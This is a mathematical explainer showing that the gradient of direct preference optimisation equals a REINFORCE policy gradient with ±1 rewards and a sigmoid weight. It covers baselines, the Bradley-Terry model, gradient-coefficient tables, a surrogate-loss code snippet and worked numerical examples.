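# DPO and REINFORCE: why the gradient of direct preference optimisation is a signed, scaled policy gradient

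## Background: policy gradients, baselines and learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. DPO minimises a classification-style loss and needs neither a scoring model nor sampling during training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

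Three decades before DPO, Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms for networks with random outputs. The network produces an output and receives a single number as its reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable.

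DPO fits preference labels and REINFORCE maximises reward, but their parameter updates have the same form. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, rewrote the DPO gradient as a REINFORCE gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 and one extra weighting factor. Checking this claim requires the policy gradient and its baselines, as well as the preference model and penalised objective from which the DPO loss is derived.

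### A whole response as one action

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense: for a prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x). It produces the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so that this probability is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

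The log-probability of a response is a sum of one term per token, so its magnitude grows quickly with length. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The score function is s(y) = ∇ log π(y|x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. It points in the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of y fastest, and it is also a sum of one term per token.

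One could also treat each token as an action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, does this and trains a second network to estimate the reward each unfinished response will earn. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unnecessary when the reward arrives only at the end, as when a model scores the finished text. They treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, a set-up called a contextual bandit. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama models on summarisation and dialogue data, modelling whole responses did not reduce performance.

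Cai derived the gradient token by token and arrived at the same expression as for the whole response, because appending a token to a text is a deterministic step and the reward depends only on the finished response. With a single reward, every token gets the same coefficient, whether it belongs to a good sentence or a bad one. Williams had already found the multi-step form of REINFORCE especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past time steps.

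### REINFORCE

Let r(y) be the reward of response y to a fixed prompt. The aim is to maximise the expected reward J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. The derivation takes three lines:

∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y|x)

= Σ_y π(y|x) r(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

= E_π[r(y) s(y)]

The first line holds because the reward does not depend on the parameters, and the second because ∇ log π = ∇π / π. In the third, E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. There are too many possible responses to compute the sum directly, but we can estimate the average by drawing a response and multiplying its score by its reward. We then take a step in the resulting direction. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a human rating or from a program that checks an answer.

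Williams coined the name REINFORCE as an acronym for his update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The three factors are now called the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the score. His first theorem is that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average update equals that rate times ∇J, but single runs can still go wrong. He notes that in a special case with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm always settles permanently on one action, with a positive probability that it is the worse one.

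As a numerical example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. A single parameter θ controls the policy, with π(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and π(A) = 0.2 at the start. Differentiating the log-probabilities gives s(A) = 1 − π(A) = 0.8 and s(B) = −π(A) = −0.2. If A earns a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the true gradient is 0.2 × 3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 2 × (−0.2) = 0.16. This is positive, so a small step along the gradient makes A, the response with the higher reward, more likely.

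A single REINFORCE step uses only one of the two responses. With a learning rate of 0.5, drawing A moves θ up by 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2, which raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.45. Drawing B moves θ down by 0.2, which lowers the probability of A to 0.17. B is drawn four times in five and its reward is positive, so most steps make the worse response more likely. The average step still moves θ up, because the less frequent steps for A are much larger.

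### Baselines, and where they need on-policy samples

The remedy is to subtract a constant b, the baseline, from every reward. What remains, r(y) − b, is the advantage of the response, and its sign decides whether the step makes that response more or less probable. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because the score function has mean zero under the policy:

E_π[s(y)] = Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

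Hence E_π[(r(y) − b) s(y)] = E_π[r(y) s(y)] for any b that does not depend on the sampled response, though b may depend on the prompt. PPO uses its second network's estimate as b. Ahmadian and colleagues mention the running average of all past rewards as an option that takes little compute and adds no parameters.

The proof uses the sampling distribution only once, when the factor π(y|x) in the average cancels the 1/π(y|x) in the gradient of the logarithm. They cancel only if the responses come from the same policy whose score we are computing. Training is on-policy when they do, and off-policy when they come from some other distribution μ, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model or a file of old data. Off-policy, the average of the score is Σ_y μ(y) s(y), which is generally not zero, so subtracting a baseline generally changes the expected gradient.

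For the two-response example, the table lists the update (r − b)s for four baselines, its average when responses are sampled from the policy, and its average when A and B are sampled equally often.

| Baseline b | Update on drawing A | Update on drawing B | Average, on-policy (0.2 and 0.8) | Average, off-policy (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
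| 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

With on-policy sampling, the baseline changes the variance of the update but not its average. With b = 2.2, the expected reward, both draws push towards A, and the standard deviation of the update drops from 1.12 to 0.24. Williams observed that any baseline between the two rewards makes both draws push the same way. The variance is lowest at b = 2.8 rather than at the expected reward. It falls to zero there, but this depends on having two responses and one parameter. In general, the constant that minimises variance is harder to estimate than the mean reward, and Williams reports only a slight gain in speed from using it.

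Off-policy, the baseline changes the average update, and at b = 3.5 that update points towards the worse response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same observation for language models. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) use this effect in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, where their analysis shows that shifting the baseline by a constant makes the learner more conservative about responses with little coverage in the data. Multiplying each term by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y) restores the on-policy average, but adds variance that grows with the length of the response.

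In practice, training can be more or less on-policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) distinguishes the sampler policy, which generates the responses, from the learner policy, which the optimiser updates, and says that some mismatch between them is inevitable in working systems. The mismatch can be small. PPO clips an update when the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the sample, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that this happened less than 5% of the time in their runs.

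### Two samples and the leave-one-out baseline

If one draws several responses to the same prompt, each can take the average reward of the others as its baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed this for a model that learns to solve the travelling salesman problem, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to language models under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). For k responses the estimate of the gradient is

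(1/k) Σ_i (r_i − average reward of the other k − 1) s_i

where r_i and s_i are the reward and score of the i-th response. The baseline for each response is random, but the responses are independent draws, so it carries no information about the response to which it applies and the mean-zero argument goes through.

With two responses, the baseline for the first is the reward of the second and the other way round:

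½ (r_1 − r_2) s_1 + ½ (r_2 − r_1) s_2 = ½ (r_1 − r_2)(s_1 − s_2)

The estimate is the difference of the scores, s_1 − s_2, multiplied by half the difference in reward. Adding a constant to both rewards therefore doesn't change it. If the rewards are +1 and −1, the multiplier is 1 and the update is s_1 − s_2.

In the running example, both draws are the same response 68% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. In the other 32%, it is ½ × 1 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, whichever response comes first. The average is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, which again equals the true gradient. No pair now pushes the model towards B, but the 68% with a zero estimate are wasted. When responses are long, the model will seldom draw the same text twice, and the wasted pairs are instead those with equal rewards.

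Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) derived the same expression differently in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. They started from REINFORCE with the expected reward as baseline, wrote that expectation as an average over a second response, and then averaged over the pair's two orderings. Their formula also includes importance ratios for samples from an older policy. For on-policy samples, these ratios equal 1 and the formula reduces to ½ (r_1 − r_2)(s_1 − s_2).

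### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

So far the reward has been a given number. No such number is available for qualities such as helpfulness, and people find it hard to score a text but easier to say which of two texts is better. Preference data therefore consist of triples of a prompt x, a chosen response w and a rejected response l.

To get from choices to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden reward and

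P(w preferred to l) = exp r(w) / (exp r(w) + exp r(l)) = sigmoid(r(w) − r(l))

with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of noisy judgement: the judge perceives each reward plus an independent random error with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and picks whichever total is higher. With rewards of 3 and 2, A wins 73% of comparisons. The remaining 27% of labels favour the worse response, and the model counts on that. (Readers who compare formulas should know that the sigmoid form printed by Wu and colleagues has the sign of the difference reversed, and that the reward-model loss in Ahmadian and colleagues contains a stray logarithm.)

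In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to such data by maximum likelihood, minimising −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)) over all pairs. This loss depends only on differences in reward, so the data cannot determine the overall level of reward for a prompt, because adding any amount f(x) to the rewards of all its responses leaves every preference probability the same. Wu and colleagues criticise PPO because such a shift can change the result of training even though it carries no information about preferences. The shift does not affect the two-sample estimator.

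The model also has a substantive weakness, because it places every response on one scale and so cannot represent cyclic preferences. Groups of people can produce cycles even when each member is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three judges, who rank the responses y3 over y1 over y2, y2 over y3 over y1, and y1 over y2 over y3. Two thirds of the judges prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce these pooled preferences. DPO inherits the assumption of a single scale, so its derivation holds only to the extent that such a scale fits the pooled labels.

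### The penalised objective and its optimum

A policy that simply maximises a learned reward soon finds responses that score well and read badly. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without a penalty the text loses coherence. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

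The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

REINFORCE can optimise this objective too, because it is the expected value of a modified reward, R(y) = r(y) − β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Unlike the reward in the derivation above, R depends on the policy's parameters, which adds the term −β E_π[s(y)] to the gradient. This term is zero, so the gradient is again E_π[R(y) s(y)].

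Unusually, one can also write down the solution. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y)/β)

Here Z(x), the normaliser, makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting r(y) = β log π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x) into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when π = π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and their rewards are 3 and 2, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.40 at β = 1, 0.9998 at β = 0.1, and 0.22, barely above the reference, at β = 10.

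The formula is exact but impractical for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible sequences of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore uses PPO or REINFORCE instead.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy is best. The answer is the expression already used above:

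r(y) = β log π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

The intractable part, β log Z(x), is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model looks only at differences between two of them. It cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = sigmoid(β log π_r(w|x)/π_ref(w|x) − β log π_r(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))

The last step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of π_r and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. Let m be the log-ratio margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response over that of the rejected one, relative to the reference:

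m = log π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)

The DPO loss for one pair is then

L = −log sigmoid(β m)

The DPO loss is the loss of an RLHF reward model with the reward replaced by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward. The implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt.

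At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. In the running example with β = 1, the optimal policy has log-ratios of 0.705 for A and −0.295 for B. The margin is 1, which equals the difference between the two rewards, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the probability that the judges prefer A.

The derivation guarantees less than it appears to, because the closed form describes the best of all possible policies, while the loss constrains π only on the responses in the data. Zeng and colleagues stress that dropping the explicit optimality condition enlarges the set of solutions, so DPO and RLHF are not equivalent in general, even though they start from the same objective.

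Computing the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference, and requires no sampling from the policy. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference policy generates both responses, so the data is on-policy for the first step and off-policy from the second. Other developers have used data that was off-policy from the start. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 generated the chosen responses and the 0.6-billion-parameter version generated the rejected ones.

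## Deriving the DPO gradient and matching it to REINFORCE term by term

### Differentiating the loss

For one labelled pair, the DPO loss is L = −log sigmoid(h), where h = βm is the implicit reward margin. By the chain rule, its gradient is the derivative of L with respect to h times the gradient of h with respect to the model's parameters.

For the first factor, the sigmoid has the derivative sigmoid(z)(1 − sigmoid(z)), and 1 − sigmoid(z) equals sigmoid(−z). Dividing by sigmoid(h), as the logarithm requires, leaves

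d/dh [−log sigmoid(h)] = −sigmoid(−h)

For the second factor, write the margin out in full:

h = β [log π(w|x) − log π_ref(w|x) − log π(l|x) + log π_ref(l|x)]

The two reference terms do not depend on the parameters, so their gradients are zero. The gradients of the other two are the score functions of the chosen and the rejected response:

∇h = β (s(w) − s(l))

Training descends the loss, so the direction of the update is the product of the two factors with the sign reversed:

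−∇L = β sigmoid(−h) (s(w) − s(l))

The update is a positive number times the score difference. A small enough step along it increases log π(w|x) − log π(l|x), because the score difference is the gradient of that quantity.

In the two-response example, where A is chosen over B, the score difference is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The log of π(A)/π(B) is θ, so the margin m is how far θ has moved from its starting value. With β = 1, the gradient for this pair is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once θ has risen by 1, and 0.05 once it has risen by 3.

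Lambert derives the formula above by the same steps, as do Rafailov and colleagues in their main text. Their appendix, however, contains a sign error. It swaps w and l in the first line of the derivation and ends with sigmoid(+h) as the weight. At h = 1 that gives 0.73 instead of 0.27, and the error grows with the margin. A program written from the appendix would make its largest updates on the pairs that the model already orders correctly.

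### Where the reference policy goes

The reference policy appears only in the weight, through h, and not in the direction of the update. Lambert points out that because the reference policy is constant, one can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and store them, which halves peak memory use.

Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 nats above that of the rejected one. If the reference policy has a gap of 10 nats, the margin is 10, and with β = 0.1 the weight is 0.27. If the reference gap is 30 nats, the margin is −10 and the weight is 0.73. The second update is almost three times as long as the first but points in the same direction. For a batch of pairs, the reference policy can also change the direction, because the batch gradient is a weighted sum of score differences and a different reference changes the weights.

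The separation is easiest to see in a log-linear policy, for which *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works out the gradient. Such a policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(v·φ(x, y)) and rescales, where φ is a fixed list of numerical features and v holds the trainable parameters. The normaliser cancels, as it did in the DPO loss, and the update becomes

β sigmoid(−β v·δ) δ, with δ = φ(x, w) − φ(x, l)

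The features never change, so repeated updates on one pair move v along a straight line in shrinking steps. In a neural network, the path bends because the score difference, which depends only on the policy's own gradients, changes as the parameters change.

### The match with rewards of +1 and −1

Now take the same two responses and apply REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the chosen one, −1 for the rejected one, and a baseline of 0. The average over the two samples is

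½ [(+1) s(w) + (−1) s(l)] = ½ (s(w) − s(l))

The DPO update is this average multiplied by a positive factor:

−∇L = 2β sigmoid(−h) × ½ (s(w) − s(l))

When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero and every pair has the weight sigmoid(0) = ½, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* also notes. The factor is then β for every pair, so the match extends to the whole batch. With plain gradient steps, the first DPO step at learning rate η equals the first REINFORCE step at learning rate βη. From the second step on, the margins and therefore the weights differ between pairs, and no single learning rate reproduces the DPO update.

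The two gradients match only if the baseline is zero. With a nonzero baseline b, the REINFORCE average becomes ½ [(1 − b) s(w) − (1 + b) s(l)], and the two coefficients are not equal and opposite. When they are equal and opposite and both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence's tokens contribute identical terms to both scores, which cancel. Only the tokens from the first difference onwards then contribute terms to the update.

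For the same rewards, the leave-one-out formula gives s(w) − s(l), twice the estimate without a baseline. In a labelled pair, the baseline is always the opposite of the response's own reward, so the advantage of the chosen response is 1 − (−1) = 2. The mean-zero argument requires a baseline that is independent of the response it applies to, and this one is not. For preference labels, the leave-one-out baseline therefore only doubles the step size.

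The score function appears in the two gradients for different reasons. In REINFORCE, it comes from differentiating the probability of drawing a response, while the reward is treated as a constant. DPO draws no responses during training, and its score function comes from differentiating the reward. For any Bradley-Terry reward model, the gradient of the log-likelihood on a pair is sigmoid(−(r(w) − r(l))) times (∇r(w) − ∇r(l)). DPO's reward is β log(π/π_ref), whose gradient is βs. The two formulas therefore agree because DPO's reward model is built from the policy's log-probability. Any result about the direction of a single update carries over, but a result that depends on how the responses were drawn needs a separate argument.

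### Two different halves

Papers give different constants here, mostly because two unrelated factors of one half can appear. One comes from averaging over two responses. The other is sigmoid(0), which appears in the DPO weight only when the margin is zero.

Wu and colleagues observed in 2023 that the DPO gradient points in the same direction as their pairwise policy gradient, but they divide both gradients by two. The factor of one half is correct for the policy gradient, where it comes from averaging over the two orderings of the pair, but differentiating the DPO loss does not produce it. Cai starts from an average over two samples, but the sum contains the same bracket twice, so the one half cancels. Cai's DPO objective has no minus sign in front, so it is maximised.

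Checking the formula at a margin of zero settles most such cases, because the ascent direction there must be (β/2)(s(w) − s(l)). A coefficient of β/4 means there is an extra factor of ½, and a coefficient of ½ means the leading β is missing. The leading β is easy to overlook because it only rescales the learning rate, whereas the β inside the sigmoid changes the relative weight of pairs.

### Tables of gradient coefficients

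Cai was not the first to put DPO and policy gradients into one formula. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, contains a template that covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO alike. Each method's gradient is an average, over some source of data, of

(1/|y|) Σ_t GC × ∇ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and GC is the gradient coefficient, which says how strongly to reinforce or penalise a token. A method is then a choice of data source, reward function and rule for turning rewards into coefficients. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, later took over the template and extended it to many newer methods, adding REINFORCE itself. The table gives the main entries, with the DPO coefficients in the form used by Wang and colleagues.

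| Method | Who generates the responses | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Authors of curated demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model before training | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| REINFORCE | The current policy | r(y) |
| PPO, one update per batch | The current policy | Estimated advantage of the token |
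| DPO | The model before training, or another source | +β sigmoid(−h) for chosen, −β sigmoid(−h) for rejected |

Online and offline rejection-sampling fine-tuning have the same coefficient and differ only in which model generates the responses. *DeepSeekMath* compares them on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. They perform about equally early in training, but the online version does clearly better later, when the policy has moved away from the model that generated the offline data. So methods with the same coefficient can produce different results. In the same experiments, results also improve when the coefficient depends on the size of the reward instead of being the same for all correct answers. DPO's labels do not record the size of the reward.

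The DPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length, which the standard DPO loss does not do. The printed gradient coefficient does not match this objective. It lacks the leading β, and it compares the log-ratio of the t-th token in one response with that of the t-th token in the other, which is undefined past the end of the shorter response. Differentiating the stated objective gives one coefficient for all tokens of a response, based on the averaged log-ratios of both full responses. Length averaging also affects the match with REINFORCE. The direction becomes s(w)/|w| − s(l)/|l|, so a token in a 100-token chosen response counts four times as much as a token in a 400-token rejected one, and a shared opening no longer cancels.

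Wang and colleagues restore the β and state that the coefficient is constant across tokens. Their general template still has the factor 1/|y|, which one must drop to recover the DPO gradient they derive. They add that DPO needs no importance ratio because its data are fixed and independent of the policy. That is correct for DPO as a supervised loss, but the same update would need an importance ratio if it were read as an estimate of an on-policy gradient.

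### Which part is the reward?

Cai concludes from this match, contrary to the DPO paper, that the +1 and −1 are the true rewards. Swapping the signs, so that the chosen response gets −1 and the rejected one +1, pushes the model towards the responses people disliked. No change to the sigmoid's argument can have this effect, because the sigmoid is always positive. Cai therefore treats the term with the log-ratios as a dynamic weight that prevents large updates on pairs the model has already separated.

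Cai extends this reading to Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and to contrastive preference learning, a method from sequential decision-making. KTO trains on single responses marked as good or bad, rather than on pairs. Its gradient also has a sign for the label and a factor computed from the log-ratio. This factor is sigmoid(u) sigmoid(−u), where u is β times the distance of the log-ratio from a reference point. It peaks at ¼ when u = 0 and falls off on both sides, reaching 0.045 at u = 3 or −3. In DPO, by contrast, a hard pair with a margin of h = −3 gets a weight of 0.95. Cai's argument is algebraic, and the paper does not test its proposed general framework with experiments.

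Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log π/π_ref as the model's estimate of how good a response is, and they describe the factor sigmoid(−h) as a higher weight where that estimate is wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, sigmoid(h) is the probability of the observed label under the implicit reward, so sigmoid(−h) is the probability of the opposite label. In logistic regression the same quantity is the residual, the label minus the prediction. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that among all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log π/π_ref, so the implicit reward of a trained policy is well defined. Lambert likewise calls it a common misunderstanding that DPO trains a policy directly instead of "learning a reward model at its core".

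As an account of what plays the reward's part in REINFORCE, Cai's reading is the better one. A short calculation shows what would happen if the log-ratio took that part. With responses drawn from the current policy, the average update would be

E_π[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) s(y)] = β ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If the implicit reward were used as the reward in REINFORCE, the model would learn nothing at the start, because every log-ratio is zero. Later it would move away from the reference policy regardless of the preference labels. In the standard DPO code, the loss function returns the implicit rewards detached from the gradient, and they are used only for monitoring.

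But +1 and −1 are unusual rewards because they depend on the comparison, so the same response may get +1 in one pair and −1 in the next. In the running example, the judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, so A's average reward over many comparisons with B is 0.46. Against a stronger response, A's average would be lower, even though A has not changed. The hidden reward in the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, depends only on the response, and DPO fits the log-ratio to that reward.

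The readings also explain different things. Treating the sign as the reward explains which way a pair pushes, why DPO doesn't need scores, and when it starts to matter where the responses came from. It doesn't explain why the weight is sigmoid(−h) rather than some other positive function that decreases with the margin. The implicit reward explains both that and why conflicting labels can balance at a finite margin, because the weight measures how far the prediction is from the label. It is therefore better to treat the sign as the reward when borrowing results about baselines or variance, but the implicit reward is needed to work out where training will settle.

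### What the weight does

The sigmoid factor is only a weight, but removing it can make the model's output meaningless. Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline omits it, maximising log π(w|x) and minimising log π(l|x). Its update is therefore the unweighted score difference, or REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 on a fixed set of pairs. On summarisation prompts from Reddit, the resulting model produced a few words followed by "when" repeated dozens of times. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless, but kept it for a simpler sentiment task.

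They attribute this failure to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and the gradient shows how it can happen. A log-probability has no lower bound, so with a constant coefficient the objective keeps improving as the rejected response's probability falls towards zero. Removing the weight also removes the reference policy from the update, since the weight was the only place it appeared. The evidence for the failure is two printed samples and a general remark, with no measurements, but the degeneration in the samples is obvious.

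Cai calls the weight a soft version of PPO's clipping rule, but the two are only loosely similar. As Wang and colleagues write it, PPO sets the gradient to zero once the probability of a well-rewarded action has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value under the sampling policy, or once that of a badly rewarded action has fallen by the same proportion. In DPO, a 20% rise in the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is a margin of 0.18 nats, which lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.495 when β = 0.1. The weight drops below 0.05 only at a margin of about 29 nats, when the ratio has grown by a factor of six trillion, though over a few hundred tokens this is a modest change per token. PPO also measures change from the policy that generated the latest batch, while DPO measures it from a reference that stays fixed for the whole run.

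Other weights are possible, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) tests a family of them on an agent that answers questions using search and coding tools. Each weight is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong ordering of a pair, raised to the power γ + 1, so a larger γ makes the weight fall faster on pairs the model has nearly mastered. With γ = 0, the ordinary weighting, the agent answered 76.0% of the questions in the Bamboogle search benchmark and 43.3% of those in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. These scores rose to 81.6% and 50.0% at γ = 2, then fell to 75.2% and 43.3% at γ = 5. The AIME gain is only two problems out of thirty, but the pattern is the same on all four benchmarks tested, which suggests that the sigmoid is a reasonable weight but not the best for every task.

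Wu and colleagues suspected that the weight has a different effect. In their summarisation runs, DPO converged quickly but ended with a KL divergence 25% higher than that of their own pairwise method at the same reward. They attribute this to DPO moving towards the target policy regardless of the reward along the way, so its intermediate policies may not trade off reward against divergence well. The comparison cannot isolate the weight's effect, because their method also uses reward differences, importance ratios and clipping.

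### A surrogate loss with a frozen coefficient

The match is easy to turn into code. The following loss has the same gradient as DPO, although it looks like a policy-gradient loss:

```
# each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the response
pw, pl = logprob(policy, x, w),    logprob(policy, x, l)
rw, rl = logprob(reference, x, w), logprob(reference, x, l)   # constants

m    = (pw - rw) - (pl - rl)
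c    = stop_gradient(beta * sigmoid(-beta * m))
loss = -c * (pw - pl)
```

stop_gradient returns its argument unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. The gradient of the loss is therefore −c (s(w) − s(l)), which is the DPO gradient. Wu and colleagues build their loss the same way, multiplying log π(y_1|x)/π(y_2|x) by a frozen coefficient.

As a check by hand, suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −120 for the chosen response and −140 for the rejected one, and the reference policy's are −125 and −135. The log-ratios are then 5 and −5, so the margin is 10 nats. With β = 0.1, this gives h = 1, a pair weight of 0.269 and a coefficient c of 0.0269, down from 0.05 at the start of training. The factor relative to the REINFORCE average ½ (s(w) − s(l)) is 2c, or 0.054.

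The DPO loss at this point is 0.31326. Adding 0.01 to the policy's log-probability for the chosen response lowers the loss to 0.31299, and adding 0.01 to its log-probability for the rejected response raises it to 0.31353. Both changes are 0.00027, or 0.027 per nat, with opposite signs, which matches the formula. On a real model, one can compute the gradients of both losses by automatic differentiation and check that they agree for each parameter, as they should up to rounding.

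The surrogate and the DPO loss have the same gradient but different values. The surrogate's value of −0.54 in this example does not measure progress, so the DPO loss is still the quantity to log during training. The program must also recompute c at every step, since keeping the coefficient from the start of training would turn the method into the unlikelihood baseline. Omitting stop_gradient is a worse mistake, because the software then also differentiates c, which adds −β² sigmoid(h) sigmoid(−h) (pw − pl) to the coefficient. In the example this term is −0.039, which brings the total to −0.012, so the update favours the rejected response.

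The surrogate allows the algorithm to be changed in a single line. Setting c to 1 gives the unlikelihood baseline. The two-sample leave-one-out estimator comes from drawing two new responses from the current policy, scoring them with a reward model and setting c to half the difference in their rewards. The table compares that kind of REINFORCE update with DPO.

| Feature | REINFORCE on two samples | DPO on a labelled pair | Do they match? |
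|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Along the score difference | Along the score difference | Yes |
| Sign | Towards the response with the higher reward | Towards the chosen response | Yes |
| Coefficients of the two scores | Equal and opposite with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, or with the leave-one-out baseline | Equal and opposite | Yes |
| Who sampled the responses | The current policy | The reference policy, another model or people | At most on the first step |
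| Weight | Does not depend on the parameters | β sigmoid(−h), which changes as the policy changes | On the first step, up to a constant |
| Size of the reward | Scales the update | Absent: a narrow and a clear preference count alike at equal margin | Only if all rewards are +1 or −1 |

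## Working out what the average DPO update optimises

### Averaging over noisy labels

The derivation so far took the label of a pair as given, but judges disagree. Take two responses y_1 and y_2 to the same prompt, let p be the probability that a judge prefers y_1, and let h be the implicit reward margin of y_1 over y_2. If the judge picks y_1, the update is β sigmoid(−h) (s_1 − s_2). If the judge picks y_2, the responses swap roles, the margin changes sign, and the update is β sigmoid(h) (s_2 − s_1). The average over labels is

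β [p sigmoid(−h) − (1 − p) sigmoid(h)] (s_1 − s_2) = β (p − sigmoid(h)) (s_1 − s_2)

because sigmoid(−h) = 1 − sigmoid(h). Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, derive the same coefficient for a policy stored as a table of probabilities.

The update from a single label always favours the response labelled as preferred, but the direction of the average update depends on the model's current prediction. The model's predicted probability that y_1 wins is sigmoid(h). The average update favours y_1 when this probability is below p, is zero when it equals p, and favours y_2 when it is above p, even if y_1 is the better response.

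In the running example, judges prefer A to B 73% of the time. With β = 1, the first update is +0.5 for 73% of labels and −0.5 for the rest, so it averages 0.23. Once θ has risen by 1, the update is +0.27 for 73% of labels and −0.73 for the rest, so it averages zero. After a rise of 2, the average is −0.15. Without the sigmoid weight, the average would be 0.46 at every value of θ.

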